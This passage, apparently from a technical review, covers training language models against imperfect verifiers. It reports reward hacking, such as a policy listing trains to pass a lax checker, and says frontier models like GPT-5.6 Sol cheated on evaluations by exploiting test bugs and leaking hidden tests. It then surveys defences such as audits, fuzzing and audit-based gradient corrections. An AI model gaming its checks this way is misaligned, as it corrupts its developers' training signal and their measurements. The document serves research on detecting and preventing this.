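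Helff and colleagues detect such answers with a stricter checker that renames the trains and cars before applying the answer. The renaming breaks an answer that lists the old names, but not a rule about red cars.

Two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO were trained for about 500 steps, one with each checker. When the original checker supplied the reward, scores on both checkers rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero. Each checker was used for only one run, so the timing could vary with another seed, but the gap is large and the runs differed only in the checker.

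This shortcut was much easier to learn than the holes in MBPP's tests. The checker accepts a complete list of trains on every task, and the prompt contains all the names the policy needs, so a reward for listing trains on one task makes the policy more likely to list them on the next. Listing is also easy when the rule is hard to find, so a list may be the only response in its group to earn a reward. Helff and colleagues do not report how often the untrained model listed trains, but the delay until step 250 suggests that it rarely did.

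Tests of released models also link the shortcut to difficulty. Across all the models tested, 458 of the shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 in the easier half. GPT-5 nano listed trains on 184 of the 250 tasks in the hardest tier. GPT-5-mini's shortcuts increased with reasoning effort, from none in 1,000 tasks at low effort to 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort.

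Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to RLVR because none of the models trained without it produced a shortcut. However, they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR produced no shortcuts either, which weakens the comparison. The third Olmo model, which had received more reinforcement learning than its predecessor of the same size, listed trains on 13 tasks. The controlled training runs are better evidence that the checker caused the behaviour.

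*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports a further case, in which policies with 4 billion parameters were trained to explain the decisions of a rule-based program. Policies rewarded by a checker that accepted too many explanations ended with a lower true reward than those trained on an exact checker. This happened in every replication run, and the difference was statistically significant in most. A different checker that also accepted too many explanations lowered the true reward even more.

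### Cheating by frontier models

The recent evidence on frontier models comes from evaluation, not training. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. On one task, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

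The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although the model's submissions are the same in each row. Accepting the test results without further checks would have given the highest estimate.

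The model does not learn during such an evaluation, so successful exploits are not reinforced. The results show that a frontier model can find and use weaknesses in tests, which Zhang's small models gave no sign of doing, but they do not show that it learned to do so from weak tests in training. METR notes that prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

Models also differ widely in how often they cheat. On CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, cheating rates range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in tests by the security company Gray Swan. Differences in training rewards may explain part of this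 spread, but so may other safety training and the choice of test scenarios.

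## When is the noisy-channel model still good enough?

Zhang's leaky tests did little measurable harm, but experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards seem to give conflicting results on how much error is tolerable in training. Two studies report small losses with 15% or 40% of rewards reversed, while a third reports that noisy data is destructive. The studies corrupted the rewards in different ways, which explains much of the disagreement.

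### Reversing every verdict on a question

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, a forerunner of GRPO. For a randomly chosen share of the questions, they reversed the rewards of all four responses. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, but training collapsed when 50% were reversed.

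The noisy-channel model predicts this pattern. With 40% flips, J is 0.2, so learning should be slow but in the right direction. With 50% flips, J is zero. The four verdicts on a question flip together, but whether they flip does not depend on what the responses contain, so the average update is still J times the clean one.

The 72% is weaker support than it seems, however. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded stock phrases such as "first, I need to", regardless of correctness. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, then fell as responses exceeded the length limit. Most of the rise from 5% can therefore happen with little information about which answers are right. The runs also covered only about a third of the problems (150 updates of 128 questions each), so the policy had little chance to learn from the same reversed question twice.

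Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP exercises, with 16 responses per exercise. They also reversed whole groups, and drew a new flip each time an exercise came up. The table gives the average reward from correct unit tests on 90 held-out exercises, late in training:

| Groups reversed | Score | Change in points | 95% interval |
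|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.890 | – | – |
| 15% | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The intervals allow a loss of more than two points even at 15%, so the experiment does not show that such noise is harmless.

Reversing a whole group is also an unusually mild error, because it changes the sign of every GRPO advantage but not its size. If A is the clean advantage and p is the chance of a flip, the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A, even after group standardisation. The policy was trained on each exercise about 33 times, and at 15% noise the rewards ranked its programs correctly about 28 of those times.

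Flipping each response's verdict separately adds more scatter than flipping whole groups. Suppose all 16 programs in a group are correct. Reversing the whole group leaves every advantage at zero. If each verdict has its own 10% chance of flipping, at least one flips 81% of the time, and if only one flips, that program gets an advantage of about −3.8 even though it is correct. These spurious updates cancel on average, but may not cancel fully in a finite run. In Plesner and colleagues' runs, separate flips at 10% lowered the best score by 3.6 to 4.6 points, compared with 0.9 for whole groups. This suggests that Lv and colleagues were wrong to assume separate flips would barely affect the final result, though there were only two seeds for each kind of separate flip.

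Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with judge models that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's reward rose. Random flips did comparable damage only at a flip rate somewhere between 40% and 50%. Each judge had only one run. The judges also differed in both how often they erred and which responses they misjudged, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

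### Wrong answers the model already favours

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, corrupted the reference answers instead. They took an existing set of mathematics problems whose reference answers were supposed to be Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes, and found that 16.4% of those answers were correct. They argue that this contamination explains an earlier report of successful training on entirely wrong labels. They removed the correctly labeled examples and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

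When every reference answer was wrong, the policy finished 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points below on the competition problems in AIME and AMC. The average gap across the benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 with 100%. Slower learning is an unlikely explanation, because Zhu and Kang saw no further improvement after three passes through the data. The policy earned 149% more reward on average than it did with correct reference answers, because it already tended to give the wrong answers used as references. When it had several attempts at each problem, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model.

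Zhu and Kang then made half the answers in the key wrong and gave Cai and colleagues' forward correction the true noise rates. Still, neither the correction nor any of four other modified algorithms beat plain GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. The correction uses one false-negative rate for the whole dataset, but the actual rate is near zero on questions with the right key and 100% on the others. When the key is wrong, rescaling the verdict still rewards the wrong answer in the key.

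Natural labelling errors did similar harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not consistently help here either.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

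At low noise levels, the results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers is within Plesner and colleagues' interval for 10% reversed groups (−3.0 to +1.8). But the percentages measure different things. Suppose a policy answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time, gives one popular wrong answer 20% of the time and other wrong answers the remaining 70%. Reversing the verdicts on that question makes all of them wrong, while putting the popular wrong answer in the key makes only 30% of them wrong, because the verifier still rejects the other wrong answers.

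The noisy-channel model is too pessimistic about the effect of wrong keys in some cases and too optimistic in others. On that hard question, the wrong key gives ρ1 = 100% and ρ0 = 20/90, or 22%, so J is −0.22. If every question were like this, the noisy-channel model would predict a collapse, but Zhu and Kang's policy did better than the untrained model when each had one attempt. If half the questions had wrong keys and the policy's answers were otherwise similar, the average rates would be ρ1 = 50% and ρ0 = 11%, so J would be 0.39. The noisy-channel model would then predict a delay, but the real policy levelled off below the clean run.

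A likely reason is that each wrong answer in the answer key applies to only one question. The policy can learn these answers for the training problems but cannot reuse them on the test. It can still reuse the habit of putting its answer in the required box. Zhu and Kang found that rewarding the policy only for using the box worked about as well as training on wrong answers, or better.

*Checking the Checkers* resolves the conflict in a similar way and finds a wider pattern across 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Other systematic errors cause gradual or limited losses. The paper puts Zhu and Kang's wrong answers in this last group, but they fit only partly, because the policy did earn extra reward from them, although no single trick worked on every question.

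Random flips can also do serious damage. The synthesis reports losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which used a KL penalty and left out the usual clipping of large updates. It also reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the noisy-channel model predicts only a delay. So a positive J doesn't guarantee a good result in a finite run, even when the errors are random.

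The evidence behind this pattern is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most tasks are mathematical, policies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single seed. Some Qwen models may also have been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 do not transfer to Llama or OLMo. Zhu and Kang partly avoid this problem because they also tested on competitions held after their model's release.

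### How far can an error rate move?

Fixed error rates are a reasonable approximation if training cannot make accepted errors much more common. Two bounds limit how much more common these errors can become, and both apply even if we don't know which responses trigger them.

The first follows from the KL-regularised optimum, which multiplies the probability of every accepted response by e^(1/β) and then rescales. Rescaling can only lower the result, because the first step reduces no response's weight. (The same limit holds for any rewards between 0 and 1.) If H is the probability of an accepted error at the optimum and H_ref its probability under the reference model, then

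H ≤ e^(1/β)·H_ref.

At β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, so accepted errors that start at 2% of responses can reach at most 14.8%. On the earlier hard prompt, which also had 1% correct responses, the exact figure is 12.4%. The bound becomes vacuous when it reaches 100%. This happens at β = 1/ln 50, or about 0.26, for errors that start at 2% of responses, and at about 0.07 for a trigger that starts at one response in a million. Neither Lv and colleagues nor Plesner and colleagues used a KL penalty, so the bound does not apply to their runs. It also does not cover a network that cannot reach the ideal optimum.

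Pinsker's inequality applies to any trained policy, whatever the algorithm:

|H − H_ref| ≤ √(KL/2).

At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), the probability of an accepted error can change by at most 10 percentage points, so 2% can grow to at most 12%. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. The divergence adds up over the tokens in a response, so a 1,000-token response reaches 2 nats with an average of only 0.002 nats per token.

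Sorting responses into accepted errors and everything else gives a tighter limit, because merging outcomes cannot increase the KL divergence. If accepted errors start at 2% of responses, the limit at 0.02 nats falls from 12% to about 5.4%. At 2 nats the limit is still about 67%, and it reaches 100% only at 3.9 nats.

A developer can estimate KL from the policy's own samples, but needs an audit to estimate H_ref. ρ0 can also change when KL is small. Suppose a policy starts with 90% correct responses, 1% accepted errors and 9% rejected errors, and moves to 97%, 1% and 2%. The KL is only about 0.04 nats, but ρ0 rises from 10% to 33%, even though accepted errors are still 1% of responses.

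### Testing the assumption

A developer can compare a real verifier with the noisy-channel model before relying on it. Most of the tests need audits:

| Test | Result if the model holds | Audit needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the same response many times | Acceptance rates cluster at ρ0 and 1 − ρ1 | No |
| Compare kinds of response | Every kind has the same ρ0 and ρ1 | Yes |
| Measure error correlation within groups | Zero among responses with the same true correctness | Yes |
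| Measure error rates at several checkpoints | The rates stay constant | Yes |

If a judge can give different verdicts on the same response, judging a few hundred responses ten times each would be a useful start in testing whether its error rates vary with the response. If ρ0 is 0.1 and ρ1 is 0.2 for every response, wrong responses should pass about once in ten tries and correct ones about eight times. Fewer than 3% of responses should pass exactly five times, so if many more do, that would show that the error rates vary.

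Repeating a deterministic check reveals nothing new, and rerunning a judge at temperature 0, the setting Plesner and colleagues used, reveals little. A developer can instead rewrite a trusted answer without changing its value, for example by turning 1/2 into 0.5. Any rejection is then a false negative, so no audit is needed. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* describes an earlier test of this kind on rewrites of 4,990 reference answers, in which acceptance rates differed by 41.3 points between four rule-based checkers. However, rewriting cannot measure false positives on the policy's natural mistakes.

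Comparing kinds of response requires marking samples by hand, sorted by features such as answer format, length or opening phrase. Distinguishing a false-positive rate of 10% from one of 30% takes about 60 incorrect responses of each kind. The responses compared should be to the same prompts, since otherwise a difference in difficulty could look like an effect of wording. In the same study, human markers labelled 5,556 answers. A flexible checker agreed with them on every answer with a written unit, while exact matching agreed on 60% of those answers. On answers ending in a full stop, exact matching agreed with the markers on 84% and the flexible checker on 75%. A single error rate for each checker would not show this reversal.

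Differences in ρ0 are a more serious warning than differences in ρ1, especially if the policy can easily produce the feature that raises ρ0.

Correlation within groups is harder to interpret. The study estimated a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors in 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, so each group carried about as much information as 1.7 independent verdicts. But pooling prompts can create correlation even when the noisy-channel model holds exactly. Suppose a verifier rejects 20% of correct responses at random and makes no other errors, and the policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest. All the errors then fall on the solved prompts, producing a correlation of 0.11. The study lists prompt difficulty as a possible explanation for its result, so 0.53 does not show that errors depend on the response once the prompt is fixed. Computing the correlation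 separately for correct and incorrect responses would remove the correlation in the example, but not correlation caused by error rates that differ between prompts.

The checkpoint test has to use the policy's latest outputs rather than a fixed set of responses. *Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting both error rates at the start and end of training, alongside a trusted reward. Audits between those points can catch a temporary rise in errors or a late failure. The accepted-error share is a better warning sign than ρ0, and about 200 accepted responses per checkpoint are usually enough to detect a rise in that share from 10% to 20%. Early audits cannot show that a verifier will stay reliable over a longer run, since Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge failed late in training.

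## What can repair training when errors depend on the response?

Audits at checkpoints can show that a policy is drifting toward errors the verifier accepts, but they do not stop the drift. The remedies differ mainly in how much information about correctness they add beyond the verifier's verdicts.

### Remedies that add no information

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, which slows both the drift and the growth of correct responses. On the earlier hard prompt, no value of β changes the ratio of accepted errors to correct responses at the optimum. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that, in practice, training often uses little or no KL penalty.

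Moya and colleagues also tested a penalty on the squared length of the reward gradient, which favours policies whose reward changes slowly as the parameters change. Their bandit had two equally common groups of accepted responses, and they judged each run twice, once with each group labelled correct. Without the penalty, every update helped the second group at the expense of the first. With the heaviest penalty, fewer than a quarter of the updates helped the first group at the expense of the second, and later both groups grew. A developer who does not know which group is correct cannot tell how heavy to make the penalty.

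Early stopping gives the policy less time to learn the verifier's errors, but it requires knowing when to stop. Even perfect timing would give an accuracy of only 7.4% in the three-parameter run on the hard prompt. Stopping at the peak would also have helped the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained against a weak medical judge, but the judge's reward kept rising after the peak, so it couldn't have shown when to stop.

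Rescaling the verdict fails for the reason given earlier: a correct response and an accepted error still receive the same reward.

### Using audits in the reward

An audit can distinguish a correct response from an error that the verifier also accepted. Suppose a developer audits each accepted response with probability ρ and subtracts 1/ρ from the reward of every error found. With ρ = 0.25, an accepted error gets a reward of 1 − 4 = −3 if audited and 1 if not, which averages 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 1 = 0. Correct responses keep their reward of 1. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the expected update is then the true gradient ∇V. Cai and colleagues' backward correction also aims to recover the true gradient, but it requires constant error rates, whereas auditing works for any pattern of accepted errors.

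Moya and colleagues build their correction from the same material, and they too assume no false negatives. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate and h the gradient of H, the probability of an accepted error. To estimate h, they add up the scores of the audited errors, each multiplied by 1/ρ, and divide by the number of responses sampled, including the unaudited ones. The raw audit correction changes the update from g to

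g − λh,

where λ sets its strength. At λ = 1 this equals ∇V, the update that a perfect verifier would give. A larger λ amounts to giving accepted errors a reward of 1 − λ, which is below the reward for rejected errors.

Punishing accepted errors this heavily can also suppress correct responses that resemble them. In one of the bandits, both kinds of accepted response have a large feature in common, which averages 4 for them and 0 for rejected errors. A smaller feature separates them, averaging −1 for correct responses and +1 for accepted errors. Projected audit correction therefore first removes the part of h that points along g:

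h⊥ = h − (g·h / |g|²)·g.

The update becomes g − λh⊥. Because h⊥ is perpendicular to g, the correction does not change how fast acceptance rises at that moment. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so any probability the correction removes from accepted errors goes to accepted correct responses.

At the start of this bandit, g is (0.89, 0.11) and h is (0.44, 0.39) along the two features. Projection leaves h⊥ = (−0.04, 0.33), which lies almost entirely along the feature that separates errors from correct responses. The published settings imply the following initial rates of change, in percentage points per hundredth of a unit of training time:

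| Update | Correct responses | Accepted errors | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | +0.36 | +0.44 | +0.80 |
| Raw correction, λ = 1 | +0.27 | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Raw correction, λ = 6 | −0.17 | −1.65 | −1.83 |
| Projected correction, λ = 6 | +1.02 | −0.22 | +0.80 |

Selective control, which requires accepted errors to fall without any loss of correct responses, is a demanding standard. In the λ = 1 row, even a perfect verifier would not meet it, because learning the large feature initially makes both accepted errors and correct responses more likely. The projected update does better on correctness than the perfect verifier's update only because it is about four times as long.

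### What Theorem 5.1 requires

Moya and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that the projected correction lowers the growth rate of accepted errors by λ|h⊥|² and raises that of correct responses by the same amount. It achieves selective control whenever

λ|h⊥|² > h·g,

so that the correction outweighs the push that the verdicts give to accepted errors. For policy B, which began with 20% correct responses and 60% accepted errors, this requires λ above 1.04. A λ above 0.29 is enough to shrink the accepted-error share q, though accepted errors then still become more common overall.

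The theorem also bounds q over a period of training:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt)·q(0) + (D / 4λκ)·(1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here D is the maximum rate at which the verdicts increase log(H/V), and κ sets a minimum strength for the correction by requiring that |h⊥|² divided by the acceptance rate always be at least κq. If q starts at 50%, with λκ = 1 and D = 0.2, the upper bound on q falls to 7.2% after three units of time and approaches 5%.

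These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The theorem uses a fixed set of audited responses and requires any accepted error outside that set to have zero probability throughout training. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so the audits would have to cover every possible accepted error. The correction also weakens as it succeeds, because h is H times the average score of accepted errors and shrinks with H. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, overall correctness can fall even while accepted errors decline.

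Auditing only some of the errors can still work if the audited errors are similar enough to the rest that correcting them also discourages the others. In a bandit with a small neural network, accepted errors stayed common when the audits covered few of them, but nearly disappeared when the audits covered more.

### The language-model test

Moya and colleagues then applied both corrections to the digit-replacement task, in which plain GRPO had nearly eliminated correct responses. Here they audited a random share of the policy's current accepted responses, so any accepted error could come up for audit. They also scaled each correction to be at least as long as GRPO's own step, which kept it from fading as errors became rare. Each run lasted 20 rounds and 320 responses, and the table gives averages over five seeds on test prompts:

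| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Raw correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Raw correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The audits made a very large difference, but the projection mattered much less. The projection sped up learning, with 85.0% of responses correct after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the raw correction. By the end, the raw correction was slightly ahead in all four comparisons, including one at half coverage and one from a different starting mixture. No run used the audited labels directly as rewards, so the experiment does not show how much either correction adds to the labels.

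The task also suited auditing. The errors came mostly from one habit, copying a hint, so the policy could learn about nearly all of them from each audited error. The policy already gave correct answers 30% of the time, and the audit labels were exact. The projected correction used about 293 audits per run at full coverage and 72 at quarter coverage. In runs the size of Egashira and colleagues', with 128,000 responses, if the verifier accepted 60%, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses would take about 19,000 audits, or about 640 hours at two minutes each.

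### How many audits are enough?

Monitoring a policy takes far fewer audits than correcting it. If a fraction q of accepted responses are wrong, the chance that n random audits find no error is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of

q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 300 audits find no errors, the accepted-error share is below about 1%. Two errors in 300 would raise that bound to about 2.1%. If the auditor overlooks half of all errors, finding none in 300 audits shows only that the share is below about 2%.

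The bound applies only to the policy that wrote the audited responses. If further training doubles the odds of an accepted error every 50 updates, a share of 1% grows to 14% after 200. To be 95% confident that the bounds for ten successive checkpoints all hold, a developer has to allow each one a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%. Bounding the share at 1% then takes about 530 clean audits per checkpoint, or 5,300 in all.

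A pooled bound can also hide errors on the prompts that matter most. If hard prompts supply 1% of the accepted responses, all of those responses could be wrong without violating the bound. Auditing the hard prompts separately would reveal this.

### Auditing where errors are likely

When errors are rare, random audits mostly confirm correct responses. Audits are more efficient when they oversample suspicious responses, such as very short answers, answers to hard prompts, or answers on which two verifiers disagree. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which most of the answers that two verifiers disagreed on were incorrect.

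The estimate then has to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose the verifier has accepted 10,000 responses, of which 500 are suspiciously short. A developer audits half of the short ones and finds 50 errors, and audits 1% of the others and finds one. The raw error rate in the audits is 51 in 345, or 15%, which is far too high because short responses were audited more often. Weighting each error by the inverse of its chance of being audited gives an estimate of 50/0.5 + 1/0.01 = 200 errors, or 2% of accepted responses.

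The same weights apply in training, where an audited error gets a reward of −1 if its chance of an audit was 50% and −99 if it was 1%. The average update stays correct, but a few very large negative rewards can make individual updates erratic. In the example, the single error among ordinary responses contributes half of the estimate. If accepted errors make up 1% of the 256 responses in each step and the developer audits 1% of accepted responses, an audited error appears about once every 39 steps. Errors with no chance of an audit remain uncorrected, so even the least suspicious group needs some audits.

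A small set of true labels may help only if the problems to label are chosen deliberately. *Checking the Checkers* reports on models trained with their own majority answers as the answer key. Adding true labels for a deliberately chosen 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but adding them for a random 20% did not.

### Searching for errors before training

Developers can look for a verifier's errors before any policy has learned them. One way is fuzzing, a software testing method that runs a program on many generated inputs to make it fail. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to checkers for arithmetic answers, short Python functions and tool calls (structured requests to run a program). Ray wrote a deliberately faulty version and a strict version of each checker. A generator then altered tasks with known answers, for example by giving two contradictory answers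 or printing the expected output instead of computing it. Any case that the faulty checker accepts and the strict one rejects is a candidate exploit.

Over ten seeds, the faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Adding checks one at a time showed which ones reduced these errors. For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer lowered the rate from 83% to 23%, testing for contradictory answers made no difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance lowered the rate to zero. For programs, ignoring printed text roughly halved the rate, and adding hidden tests lowered it to zero.

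The errors were also easy to find from the rewards. When Ray drew responses from a fixed pool, two queries were enough to find an exploit in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. A simple policy that learned which template to use earned an average reward of 0.97 from the faulty arithmetic checker, while the strict checker accepted 17% of its answers. But the pool was small, many of its responses were exploits, and Ray trained no language model, so these figures do not show how soon a language model would find the same errors in training.

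The strict checker is only a proxy for correctness. Its false-positive rate of zero applies only to the kinds of errors the generator could produce, and comparing the two checkers can't reveal an error they share. Strictness can also make a correct answer look like an exploit. Math-Verify, an existing open-source checker, accepted 10 of 60 cases labelled incorrect. All ten contained the right number in ordinary prose but lacked the final-answer format that the strict checker requires. Whether to reject them is a choice about format. Another strict checker rejected all ten, but it could read only 76% of the test answers, compared with 90% for Math-Verify.

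Rates measured by fuzzing also depend on how often the test generator makes each kind of mistake. Accepting every tool call with a duplicated field does no harm if the policy never duplicates fields. Multiplying the acceptance rate for each kind of mistake by how often the starting policy makes it, as Lyu and colleagues did for contentless answers, would better show which errors to repair first.

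Where the truth can be computed exactly, an audit before training can help predict how a checker's errors will affect the policy. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measures a checker's selection error, the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher. A checker that tested only whether the cited reasons were sufficient had a selection error of 21%, compared with 31% for one with heavy random noise. But a policy exploited the first checker by padding its explanations with irrelevant reasons, and the policy's true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the checker's reward reached 0.940. The noisy checker only weakened learning. The audit predicted these patterns once it also included whether a checker scores explanations too high or too low, but the size of the damage did not replicate across training set-ups.

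### Repairing a known weakness

Once someone has found a loophole, closing it is often cheap. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an automated loop repaired 9 of 11 hackable programming tasks for $3.60. In Zhang's collection of leaky tests, repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. In tests of tool-using AI agents, tighter graders cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing how often the agents completed their tasks. Helff and colleagues' renaming check removed the train-listing shortcut during training.

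Another repair leaves the verifier unchanged and uses the policy's internal activity. Researchers compared pairs of sentences to find a pattern in that activity associated with taking shortcuts, then reduced the advantage of responses that showed it. According to *Checking the Checkers*, this lowered one small model's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised its success rate on programming problems from 1.2% to 12.0%. The information for this repair came from the sentence pairs, which describe a kind of shortcut the researchers already had in mind.

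### Retraining the verifier

Training a verifier on the policy's current responses could in principle correct unforeseen errors as they appear. Those responses need trustworthy labels, however, because retraining on the verifier's own verdicts would reinforce its mistakes. The hardened judge described earlier resisted collapse after fine-tuning on responses that had fooled it, but a new search soon found other responses that did.

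*Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that used no outside labels and rewarded the model's confidence in its own answer. The policy exploited a frozen scorer after about 100 steps. A scorer that changed along with the policy kept working for the full 150 steps, but rewards of this kind collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

Even with outside labels, retraining a verifier always lags behind changes in the policy's outputs. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, observes that training against a verifier changes the data it later receives. Continuous recalibration methods guarantee accuracy only in the long run, not after any particular number of examples. Labeled errors are also scarce. If 2% of accepted outputs are wrong, auditing 300 of them at random yields only about six errors to learn from. Targeted audits would find more, but the developer would again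 need to reweight the results to get an unbiased error rate. A verifier kept out of training is a useful check, because a policy that has only learned to satisfy the training verifier will tend to fail the held-out one.

### Combining verifiers

Combining two verifiers can reduce either kind of error, depending on the rule used. Suppose the verifiers make independent errors, each with ρ0 = ρ1 = 10%. If a response passes when either verifier accepts it, the false-positive rate rises to 19% and the false-negative rate falls to 1%. If both must accept it, the rates are reversed. J is 0.80 in both cases, so the two rules are equivalent under the noisy-channel model. When errors depend on the response, requiring both is safer, because the policy can then exploit only responses that both verifiers wrongly accept.

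The combinations that researchers have tested most in training instead accept an answer if either the rules or a model accepts it, as Huang and colleagues' two-stage verifier does. This recovers correct answers that one of the two wrongly rejects, but it can add false positives. *Checking the Checkers* reports gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points from TinyV, a small verifier used in this way, with each step taking 6% longer. Huang and colleagues' verifier gained 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

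A policy also has less opportunity to exploit a weak verifier when that verifier supplies few of the rewards. One method cited by *Checking the Checkers* uses a model that scores individual reasoning steps, but only when every response in a group has failed the main verifier. This method avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the same model supplied the reward throughout training.

Voting among judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that nine frontier judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones. In that study, adjusting the votes for shared errors closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. In another study, a different adjustment made two responses known to fool judges ineffective. Neither study trained a policy against the combined judges.

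### Choosing a remedy

The remedies have faced different errors, so their results do not rank them. The table shows what each has cost and how far it has been tested:

| Remedy | Reported cost | Errors in the tests | Tested in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | No labels | Accepted errors in a bandit | Yes, but not on a language model in this test |
| Audit correction | 72 to 293 audits per 320 responses | One copied hint | Yes, on one small model |
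| Perfect verifier on some steps | 10–50% of steps | Planted triggers | Yes, on arithmetic |
| Fuzzing | No GPU | Planted checker bugs | No |
| Judge hardening | Fine-tuning and repeated searches | Empty and stock responses | Yes, with one policy and judge |
| Model check on rejections | 6–26% more time | Rejected correct answers | Yes |
| Adjusted voting | One call per judge | Shared judge mistakes | No |

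*Checking the Checkers* found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. It found no remedy that had been shown to work against random errors, exploitable false positives and other systematic errors together.

Repairing the verifier usually costs less than paying for audits throughout training when the loophole is known. Random audits are most valuable against errors nobody anticipated, because no one has to identify the trigger first. A few hundred audits per checkpoint can bound the accepted-error share, but correcting every update may take thousands more.
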